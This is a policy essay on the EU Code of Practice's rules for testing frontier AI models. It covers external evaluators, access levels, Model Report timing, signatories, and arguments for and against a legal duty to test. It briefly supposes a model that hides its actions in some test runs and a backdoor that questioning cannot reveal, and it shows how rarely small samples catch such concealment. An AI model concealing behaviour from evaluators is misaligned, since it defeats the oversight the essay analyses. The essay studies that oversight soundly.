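The company must run its own tests and also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, proper information security, and a willingness to protect any trade secrets they need to see. "Independent" means that they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or in their management, and that the company can't control their conclusions. The definition doesn't expressly forbid the company from paying evaluators, but a small firm that earned most of its income from Heron's developer would have trouble meeting it.

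The company does not need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for the risk in question, or if the company searched early but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator.

Heron itself could hardly qualify as similarly safe. The company would have to compare it with a reference model and find no materially different way in which it could cause harm. Heron's scores on relevant benchmarks would also have to be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A flagship that is much better at hacking than its predecessor would fail this comparison for cyberattacks, though it might still pass for manipulation. Heron Mini, a cheaper and weaker version released a few months later, would probably pass for every risk.

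The exemption for later and smaller models has some gaps. Any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company runs the benchmarks itself. These can be lightweight and may miss changes in the model's behaviour, and the company only has to consider differences it knows about.

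Small gains could also add up. If Heron Mini 2 scores two points higher than Heron Mini, the company might call the gain minor and skip outside testing. It could then use Heron Mini 2 as the reference for Heron Mini 3, and so on. After five such steps, the newest model would score ten points higher than Heron Mini, and no outsider would have tested any of the versions in between. The appendix doesn't require outsiders to have tested the reference model. The company would still have to justify each comparison in a Model Report, so the AI Office could object if it noticed the pattern.

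The exemption covers companies that "fail to appoint" an evaluator, so it could apply even when a company finds a good evaluator but can't agree with it on price or confidentiality. Samwald and colleagues give a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. If the search fails, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it need not postpone the release.

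Still, a large company would find this exemption hard to defend for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because government institutes and private organisations already test for these dangers. The exemption would be more believable for a danger that few people know how to test. The chapter also says to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a company that offered evaluators impossible terms would be working against that aim.

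The rule on outside testing is therefore fairly strict for the most capable new models, but for their successors and smaller versions it depends on how closely the AI Office scrutinises the companies' justifications. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, covered independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

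### How much access is "appropriate"

An outside test is of limited use if the testers can only chat with the finished product. The Code requires "adequate" access and resources, supplied "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Such broad wording is hard to use when negotiating a contract.

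Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, one for each standard in the glossary. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Question copies from different stages of training and a helpful-only version, read the model's reasoning, and switch filters off | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, and how its safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
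| AL2, "state of the art" | Retrain it on their own data and see how likely it considered each possible next word | How the company ran its own evaluations | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Inspect and alter its internal workings | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in abilities, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the results.

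Charnock and colleagues base part of their case for AL1 on the Code's rules for monitoring after release. Once a model is released, the company must give some outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning where available. Providing this access a few weeks earlier would be about as burdensome and create similar security risks, so they conclude that companies probably have to provide it before release too. This is persuasive, since a test result that reveals a danger is far more useful before the public has the model.

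Charnock and colleagues may set the minimum too low by accepting AL1 for a frontier model. Under the chapter's opening principles, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Outside evaluators must also follow the elicitation rules in Appendix 3, which mention retraining as one technique. Someone who plans to misuse Heron may be able to retrain it to stop refusing, and testers with AL1 access could not try this. The Code is therefore better read as requiring at least AL2 for a model like Heron. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that following best practice is not necessarily enough to comply.

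AL2 combines kinds of access that companies have allowed on separate occasions. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have shown UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards and details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide this level today, but they found no case of outside evaluators trying AL3's full internal access on a model whose weights were not public.

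More access carries risks. An expert can sometimes work out a model's size and design, which competitors would like to know, from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to prepare a real attack. The company can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers work through a controlled connection, but its staff need time to set up and supervise that connection. More testing time can't fully replace access either, because some flaws, such as a hidden backdoor, may be very hard to find by asking questions, however many weeks the testers have.

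### The Model Report and when it arrives

In the Model Report, the company makes its case to the AI Office for releasing Heron. It describes how it trained the model, how it intends Heron to behave and how it expects people to use it. It explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable events would undermine that judgement, such as the publication of a reliable way to bypass Heron's cyber filter. The company also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

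The company's report must include any reports the outside testers have made available and describe the access and resources the company gave them, so the AI Office can see how they worked. If the testers had only four days with a heavily filtered version of Heron, that would be clear from the description. If no outsider took part, the company must explain which exemption it used and why it qualified.

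The required random samples of inputs and outputs let officials check the company's summary against some of the raw material. The minimum of five per relevant evaluation is small, though. Say that Heron tries to hide what it is doing in 2% of its test runs. The chance that five random samples include at least one such run is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

So the AI Office would miss the behaviour about nine times out of ten with only those five samples. It would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The Office may request more, and the company must in any case include particular runs that matter for understanding a risk. The five samples are more useful for revealing a badly designed test, such as one in which Heron keeps failing because of a software error.

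The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it releases the model, so the AI Office may first see the results on release day. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can allow the full report to arrive up to 15 business days later. In that case, the company must provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risk landscape, but it can leave the detailed test results for the full report. For Heron, that means the public could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

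After release, the company must update the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. It must finish a new assessment before releasing any change that materially alters what Heron can do. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless an exception applies, for example because the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

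Outside evaluators can publish what they find in the released model. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company may not retaliate against them or, normally, delay publication by more than 30 business days. Once the company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

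A company has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive details. CSET criticises this for severely limiting public scrutiny of the companies' practices.

### How the drafts changed

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting. They presented their first version on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and about 1,000 participants then discussed it in four working groups. Further drafts followed in December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures across its three chapters. The final text has ten commitments on systemic risk,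 down from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The rule on outside testing changed considerably between the first draft and the final text. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes the original measure, under which companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The testers could also review evidence the company had collected. The final text requires qualified independent evaluators, no longer names the AI Office as a tester, and adds the two exemptions.

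The first draft named the AI Office only as an example, using the words "such as", so it did not require the office to test every model, and a company could presumably have hired someone else. But the draft did present the regulator as a natural participant before release, while the final Code has it read the company's report. The AI Office can still test a model under its own legal powers, which it would have had under either version. The final text is much more precise about what outside testers need, including time, computing power and access to versions with fewer safeguards. A requirement for "sufficient" testing alone would have left all of that to negotiation.

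The first draft would also have required companies to report a systemic-risk model two weeks before they started training it. The final chapter has no such measure and relies on the notification the Act already requires.

### What signing changes, and who has signed

To sign the Code, a company sends the AI Office a form signed by someone authorised to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The European Commission says it then concentrates on checking whether the company follows the Code. The company knows in advance what officials will look for and has less to prove from scratch.

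Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Omnibus has since ruled out the "presumption of conformity" that CSET, writing in July 2025, said signatories would enjoy. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Code is not legally binding, so breaking a commitment does not automatically break the law. If Heron's developer skipped outside testing without an exemption, it could still argue that its own tests satisfied Article 55, though it would be doing so after promising to do more.

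In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several smaller European firms. The safety chapter does not currently apply to many of them, because it covers only the few companies with the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, for reasons that are part of the wider argument against the EU's rules. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list either.

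Article 55 applies in full to a company that hasn't signed the Code. The company must demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means" and, when the AI Office asks for evidence, explain why its own approach is good enough. It doesn't need a document called a Framework or a Model Report, and it may not need outside evaluators.

The Code will be the obvious comparison for the testing done by a company that has not signed it. The law firm Paul, Weiss headed its discussion of this point "The Code is King" in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, and CSET likewise expects the Code to indicate how deep and rigorous other companies' measures should be. If Heron's developer had not signed and gave its own staff a week to test the model, officials could reasonably ask why it needed so much less time than the Code's 20 business days. The developer would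 have a good answer if its staff had already built and checked the same tests for an earlier model, but a planned launch date would not justify the shorter period.

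## The case for a legal duty to test

Supporters of a legal duty to test frontier models for dangers before release include the experts who wrote the Code, politicians of the left and right, AI researchers, campaign groups and the head of one of the leading AI companies. Some would go much further than the EU has.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition. But they wanted the duty to stay narrow. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that, unless the Commission updated the compute threshold, hundreds of models could pass it within a few years.

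Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) think even the present law is too weak. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* describes a committee debate in May 2026 in which they called for urgent action on the security risks of models such as Claude Mythos.

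Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed safety testing that would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of releasing a model in the US. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that he cited the US government's emergency restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, as evidence that companies need predictable procedures. A company could want a rule for the predictability alone, even if it thought its own models were safe.

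Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, co-signed a letter defending the Code against last-minute attacks. In ALLAI's *Open Letter*, she rejects "the false narrative that regulation stifles innovation" and points out that AI has never operated in a lawless world. Her example is that a car must not hit people, whether a person or a computer is driving. An opponent could use the same example to ask why a duty to test is needed if the law already forbids the harm. Supporters have five main answers.

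### The harm falls on outsiders

Suppose a criminal gang uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients never bought Heron or agreed to its terms, and they had no chance to choose a safer product. The developer earns the subscription fees, but other people bear most of the loss.

If a company doesn't pay for all the damage its product might do, it will tend to spend too little on preventing that damage. This can happen even in a well-run company that calculates honestly. Say that a thorough cyber evaluation of Heron, with the safeguards that follow from it, costs €10 million and lowers the chance of a €50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The average saving to society is:

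€50,000,000,000 × 0.001 = €50,000,000

That is five times the cost. But if the courts could never get more than €5 billion out of the developer, its own average saving is:

€5,000,000,000 × 0.001 = €5,000,000

The developer would lose €5 million by doing what is best for everyone else.

One reply is that the law should make developers pay for the damage their models cause and let them choose their own precautions. That would work reasonably well when victims can trace the harm to a model and the company can afford to compensate them. It works less well for the dangers the Code covers, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and the hospital would have to prove that the gang couldn't have managed the attack without Heron.

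The EU is also still debating liability. After the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, the MEPs Axel Voss, a German conservative, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, asked it to revive the proposal. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* presents the directive as an essential complement to the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed the argument over who should pay for damage, including damage a model does during testing. Voss and Benifei want both liability and a duty to test, and having both seems the better policy for harms that no company could afford to repair.

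### Competition punishes the careful

Testing takes time, and a rival that skips it can reach customers first. Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra argues that Anthropic's and OpenAI's preparations for stock market listings encourage risk-taking (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). His argument is about incentives and doesn't show that either company has skipped a test.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the pressure, with higher numbers being better for the company. Heron's developer and one rival must each decide whether to test properly. If both skip the tests, they save money but can expect accidents that put customers off AI in general, so each does slightly worse than if both had tested.

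| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron's developer tests** | Each gets 9 | Heron's developer gets 6, rival gets 11 |
| **Heron's developer skips** | Heron's developer gets 11, rival gets 6 | Each gets 8 |

Heron's developer does better by 2 if it skips testing, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, the developer gets 11 by skipping and 9 by testing. If the rival skips, the developer gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and get 8, although each would get 9 if both tested.

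Now suppose a company that skips the tests can expect a penalty. Testing becomes the better choice, whatever the other company does, if:

11 − penalty < 9 and 8 − penalty < 6

Both conditions hold when the expected penalty is above 2. The companies then test, nobody pays the penalty, and each gets 9 instead of 8. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a law that binds it, provided the law binds its rival too.

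The expected penalty depends on the chance of getting caught. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the penalty must be four times as large to have the same effect as one that offenders are certain to face. At those odds, the Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover averages out at 0.75%, or less than three days' sales. But the Commission can also restrict access to the model, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began.

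Companies must also believe that the Commission will use its powers. In July 2026, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the signatories warned the rules would not be credible unless the Commission imposed penalties when warranted. The signatories included several MEPs and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to CERNAI, an Italian research centre whose director also signed.

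Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the law was enforced for years. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. Officials had a reason to hesitate. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, US President Donald Trump threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Uuk reports that by October, Voss was complaining that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

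The payoff table also covers only one release, whereas these companies release models repeatedly. Suppose the rival tests only as long as Heron's developer does. If Heron's developer skips testing once, it gains 2, but then both companies skip and it loses 1 on every later release. By the third later release, it has lost more than it gained. Concern for its reputation with customers could also deter it from skipping. The companies might therefore keep testing without any law.

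This is a good objection, but it holds only if the rival and the customers notice that a company has skipped its tests. It is also weak if one release could decide who leads the industry, because the company that wins may not worry much about the next round.

A testing duty can also leave developers that test worse off if some of their rivals are outside the EU's reach. Suppose Heron's developer faces an expected penalty of 3 for skipping the tests, while its rival faces none and so skips them. Heron's developer now gets 6 if it tests and 5 if it doesn't, so it tests, but it would have had 8 without the law.

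The EU avoids much of this problem because the duty covers anyone who places a model on its market. In August 2026 the Commission requested safety information from Chinese companies as well, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A rival that refused to test could not sell to the EU's 450 million consumers. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, expects firms to follow EU standards elsewhere too if that costs less than satisfying each country separately. He is less confident about countries with their own AI industries, which may prefer their own rules.

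Some supporters therefore want an international agreement. In September 2025, European lawmakers joined Nobel laureates in calling for binding "red lines" on the most dangerous uses of AI (Armangau, 2025, *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*). Finland and Norway later proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed up. Uuk notes, however, that the US government opposes international regulation.

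The table leaves out effects on the public. If each company got 10 when both skipped testing, they would be content to skip it, and the case for a legal duty would have to rest on harm to the public.

### Only the developer knows the results

Customers can compare Heron's price and speed with those of other models, but they can't easily see whether its developer spent two months looking for dangers or two days. A careful developer may therefore be unable to charge more for its care, and a careless developer's reputation is at less risk than it appears.

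Governments have had the same difficulty. Until recently, they learned about a new frontier model when the company announced it publicly or chose to tell them earlier, as Belfield pointed out in 2024. After AI agents caused security incidents in the summer of 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before going public. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes these briefings as voluntary. The companies deserve some credit for this, but officials were relying on them to report their own failures.

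Market pressure may be enough to get scores on well-known benchmarks published, because developers with good results want to share them and customers will suspect a company that publishes nothing. But customers will find it much harder to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out Heron's abilities, and Martino Lena argues that even the AI Office is "blind" to some of the choices behind a company's safety claims. Some results are also unsafe to publish. If testers find a way to get biological weapons advice past Heron's filter, the developer should tell a regulator but not the public.

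Government testers can learn a lot through voluntary agreements. UK AISI published its cyber tests of Mythos within six days, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, which summarises an article by Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain. Farrell worries that this approach relies on companies' goodwill. A developer that expected embarrassing results could decline to take part.

Companies can hide what they know about their models, which is a reason to make them share test results as well as produce them. If the law only required Heron's developer to run tests, the developer could keep the results to itself. Signatories to the Code must send their results to the AI Office without being asked, whereas under the Act alone the Commission has to request them. Employees can also reveal what a company has left out. The Code's chairs asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel in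 July 2025, and the Commission had opened one by the time enforcement began.

### Some releases cannot be undone

Once Heron's developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them if a danger is discovered later. A model available only through the company's own service can also do permanent damage, because someone who has used it to learn how to make a pathogen more infectious will still know how after the company blocks their account.

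When a harm could be permanent, it is worth accepting some delay to learn more before acting. Two months of testing that finds nothing would delay people's use of Heron by two months, but if its developer publishes the weights without testing and they turn out to be dangerous, the danger will last as long as copies exist.

The Code applies the same idea to risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. In the chapter's opening principles, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify ignoring a serious danger. Touzet similarly told Soares that officials should not ignore biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot".

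But delaying a release can also do harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities in critical internet infrastructure, and defenders who got such a model later would take longer to fix them. The precautionary principle doesn't determine how long a delay is justified. A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by giving the model to trusted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, though one that wants to publish the weights can't limit access this way.

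A further objection is that holding back one open-weight model achieves little if another that is just as dangerous is already available. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model, but not against a duty to test, because the developer would have to test its own model to know that it is no more dangerous than the other one.

### Promises can be withdrawn

A company can voluntarily promise to test its models, but the promise becomes hard to keep when people most need the company to keep it. Suppose Heron's developer promised last year to give outside evaluators 20 business days, and a rival then announces that it will launch a similar model next week. The developer could lose many of its customers by keeping its promise, while breaking it might bring a few days of bad publicity.

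The developer can avoid openly breaking its promise by revising its policy first. The Code also lets a company change its safety framework, but the company has to explain the change to the AI Office, whereas a company with a purely voluntary policy doesn't have to justify a change to any regulator.

Some promises are more likely to last, because employees may leave a company that goes back on its word and investors may worry about what else it will abandon. A legal duty is still worth having as long as the law is harder to abandon than the promise.

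Laws can change too, and so can governments' positions on regulation. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) recounts how EU negotiators finished a six-month effort to amend the AI Act in May 2026. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation for eighteen months before it began to consider compulsory evaluations. Still, a company can rewrite its own policy in an afternoon, whereas the EU could amend the Act only by negotiating in public view and passing another law. The amendments left the duties in Article 55 unchanged.

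The lawmakers who negotiated the Act have complained that a duty can also weaken while officials work out the details. In March 2025, they objected to a draft of the Code that would no longer require companies to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. "This was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", they wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), referring to the final negotiations between the EU institutions. The tests in question would examine whether a model could enable widespread discrimination or spread disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The lawmakers feared that providers with "more extreme political positions" could distort European elections.

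They got part of what they wanted. Under the final Code, companies must look for systemic risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole, but they must define measurable tiers only for the four specified risks. The episode supports their general point, because what a company has to test depends heavily on documents that are easier to change than the Act.

### Medicines, aircraft and official approval

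People who favour mandatory testing often compare AI with medicines or aircraft. According to Jordamøn, Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, likened a proposed American system to drug approval, with models cleared for public release only after safety testing.

This comparison is good in some ways. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's engines, and patients can't run clinical trials. A crash can also kill people on the ground who didn't choose to fly. In both aviation and pharmaceuticals, the law doesn't rely on a manufacturer's reputation to ensure proper testing.

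Christoph notes that incident databases in aviation and medicine also help regulators adjust their tests. Signatories of the Code must consider information about serious incidents, but he finds that the AI industry has no system for using that information to update everyone's evaluations. It also has few qualified evaluators. AI regulators could copy these parts of the older systems without having to approve each model.

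The comparison with medicines and aircraft is weaker when it comes to intended use. A company tests a medicine for a particular disease, dose and group of patients, so the regulator can weigh the benefit to those patients against the side effects. An aircraft has limits on its weight, speed and altitude, and only trained pilots may fly it. Heron has no single intended use. It might help one customer with a tax return, another with a cancer study and a third with an attack on a power station, so nobody can add up its benefits and harms across all its uses.

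The difference is partly one of degree, because doctors sometimes prescribe a medicine for a disease it was not approved to treat. Testing is still useful, because evaluators can find out whether Heron can break into a well-defended network without knowing what every customer will use it for. The comparison therefore supports a duty to test for particular dangers better than it supports a certificate that a model is safe in general.

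Supporters of official approval, which Hassett's comparison implies, need a further argument beyond the case for a duty to test. A duty to test deals with a company that doesn't look for dangers, whereas official approval deals with one that finds something worrying and wants to release the model anyway. To justify requiring approval, supporters need to show that officials would decide better than the company, or at least that officials' mistakes would do less damage.

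Harm to outsiders and competition can support either policy. The payoff table would be the same if companies were choosing between holding back a dangerous model and releasing it, so the pressure to cut corners continues after testing. But a law can also address that choice by penalizing companies that release a model without reducing its risks, which is roughly what Article 55 does. Hidden information mainly supports a duty to report the results. The fear that companies will withdraw their promises is a reason to put either policy into law, but not a reason to prefer one over the other.

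The strongest argument for requiring official approval is that a release may be irreversible, and it applies most to open weights. Under the Code, the AI Office may first see a model's test results on the day of release. Officials who disagree with the decision to release it can still ask for restrictions the following week if the model runs only on the company's own servers, but their objection comes too late if the company has published the weights. Someone could therefore consider the EU's present duty sufficient for most commercial models and still want officials to have a say before a company publishes the weights of a very capable one.

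## The case against a legal duty to test

Opponents of the EU's rules don't all want the same thing. The US government has objected to strict AI regulation in general, while Meta's complaints are mainly about the Code. Dozens of European executives asked for a two-year delay. Defenders of open-weight models worry about how safety rules would affect publishing them freely, and other critics doubt that the science of testing is mature enough to support a legal requirement. An argument against the Code, or against starting in 2025, can be right and still not justify having no legal duty to test.

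### Meta, Washington and the European executives

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He also complained of legal uncertainty and predicted that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Five months earlier, he had called a draft "unworkable and infeasible" (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*).

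Kaplan is right that the Code requires more than the Act in at least one respect, since it usually requires signatories to bring in outside testers and the Act does not. An executive at Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a similar objection in February 2025, saying that a draft's provisions on outside testing went too far. Google still signed the final version, which exempts from outside testing some models that are similarly safe to earlier ones.

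Kaplan's objection is a good reason for Meta to refuse to sign the Code, as it was free to do, but not a reason to abolish Article 55, which applies to Meta anyway. His objection would be stronger if the Code were voluntary only in name. Haeck (2025) reported in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* that the Commission had warned companies that life would be more complicated if they didn't sign. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wanted the obligations to be "somehow applicable to those that don't sign the code". If officials treated every departure from the Code as a breach, companies would face duties that no legislature had passed. The AI Office can avoid this by accepting other methods when they are good enough.

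Other critics thought the drafters had given the companies too much. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the text. CCIA, a lobby group for those companies, replied that model providers made up only 5% of the roughly 1,000 participants. That share is a poor measure of their influence, since the Commission needed only the providers' signatures.

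The US government went further than Meta. In April 2025, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". The letter also raised concerns about the Act itself, according to a person who spoke to Volpicelli and colleagues. Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" EU regulation that February, SpaceDaily notes. According to the think tank CEPA, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's safety mandate and told agencies to avoid rules that might impede innovation.

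These objections apply to almost any duty, but the administration has since weakened them by considering compulsory evaluations of its own. Trump's July 2026 threat over the Google fine concerned the EU's competition rules for digital markets, not model testing.

In July 2025, 46 European executives sent a letter urging the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, including its duties for general-purpose models. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, lists the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral among the signatories. The signatories wrote that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were putting Europe's AI ambitions at risk, but accepted that AI must be subject to "simplified and practical regulation".

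The best argument for a pause was that the duties would begin in August and the Code had still not appeared. When it did, companies had barely three weeks to study it. But fines were still a year away, so companies had more time than the dates suggest. The Commission rejected the pause, as ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports, and Mistral later signed the Code.

Most of the signatories would never have to test a frontier model. They include a supermarket chain, an airline and a board game maker, which use AI but don't train the largest models. For them the letter was mainly about the Act's other rules, some of which relied on unfinished technical standards. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) countered that industry representatives were mainly responsible for delaying those standards. The Digital SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in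 AI*, a letter on behalf of smaller firms, is also about the timetable for high-risk systems, not the testing of frontier models.

### What the tests and paperwork cost

Two often-quoted figures for the cost of complying with the Act, up to €400,000 per system or 17% of development costs, are not estimates for testing a frontier model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might sidestep the Act, cites both. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17% to a paper that Laurer and colleagues published in 2021, before legislators had added any rules for general-purpose models. It attributes the €400,000 to Koh and colleagues (2024), who estimated the cost for certain types of AI system.

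In December 2023, The Future Society, a policy organisation, estimated the cost of complying with the EU AI Act for large models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* assumes that a company hires five extra people at San Francisco salaries for at least three months, pays an outside evaluator, and sets up documentation and a quality management system. The organisation based these assumptions on interviews with AI companies and testers, published data, and costs in other regulated industries such as cars and medical devices. It then compared the total with the investment needed to build the model, including chips and a year's wages.

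| Training compute (operations) | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Share of total investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

For a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, this comes to just under €1 million on an investment of €234 million.

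The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate a low cost. Its estimate was for a draft by the European Parliament, not the final Act. It considered that draft the most demanding version under discussion, but it could not have known what the Code would require in 2025, such as defences against a team of professional hackers. It counted only the extra work, assuming that companies already had teams looking for dangers, so a company without such a team would pay more. Still, if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about 4% of the investment at the threshold.

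People have long disagreed about whether cost estimates should count work that a company might do anyway. In 2021, Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation published a much-debated estimate for high-risk systems that included the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Future Society also included this cost, so its estimate doesn't omit the item that critics cared about most.

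The computing for standard tests is cheap by comparison. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates the cost from the amount of text each model reads and writes, at April 2025 prices. Running Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, cost about $197 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and under $2 with DeepSeek-R1. A harder test of general assistants cost $1,265 with GPT-4.5.

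Tests in which the model works through many steps can cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses the measured bills on a public leaderboard, where one run of a software-engineering test exceeded $2,200 for the most expensive model. If Heron's developer ran 20 such tests ten times each, it would pay:

20 × 10 × $2,200 = $440,000

A company that spends hundreds of millions on training could easily afford that cost, but a university would struggle to. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising prices are putting some evaluations beyond the reach of academic groups, which is a problem for anyone who wants more independent testers. None of these prices covers a human uplift study or the specialists who look for new ways to misuse a model. A frontier developer's own accounts would be a much better guide to those costs than public price lists.

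### Delay and missing releases in Europe

Delay can cost far more than the tests themselves. Suppose Heron would earn €100 million a month, while the model it replaces earns €80 million. If testing delays Heron's release by a month, the developer loses €20 million in revenue, about twenty times the Future Society's estimate for a model at the threshold. It could lose more if customers switched to a rival in the meantime.

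But the delay need not be as long as the tests. Engineers can test Heron's hacking ability while colleagues finish its payment system and train the sales staff. Testing delays the release only if it is the last job left or if it reveals a problem the company has to fix, and the law is meant to cause the second kind of delay.

The App Association, a trade group for small technology firms, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 small firms in the EU, the UK and the US. The association estimated that delayed models and launches cost each European firm an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year (€94,000 to €322,000). Six in ten European and British firms said they had faced delays in getting access to frontier models.

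Most of that estimate consists of savings that firms missed while waiting for better AI. The association started with typical operating expenses of $1.75 million. It multiplied them by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the share of savings that depend on the delayed models (50%) and the share that workarounds can't recover (70%). For a delay of a year, that gives:

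$1,750,000 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ $312,000

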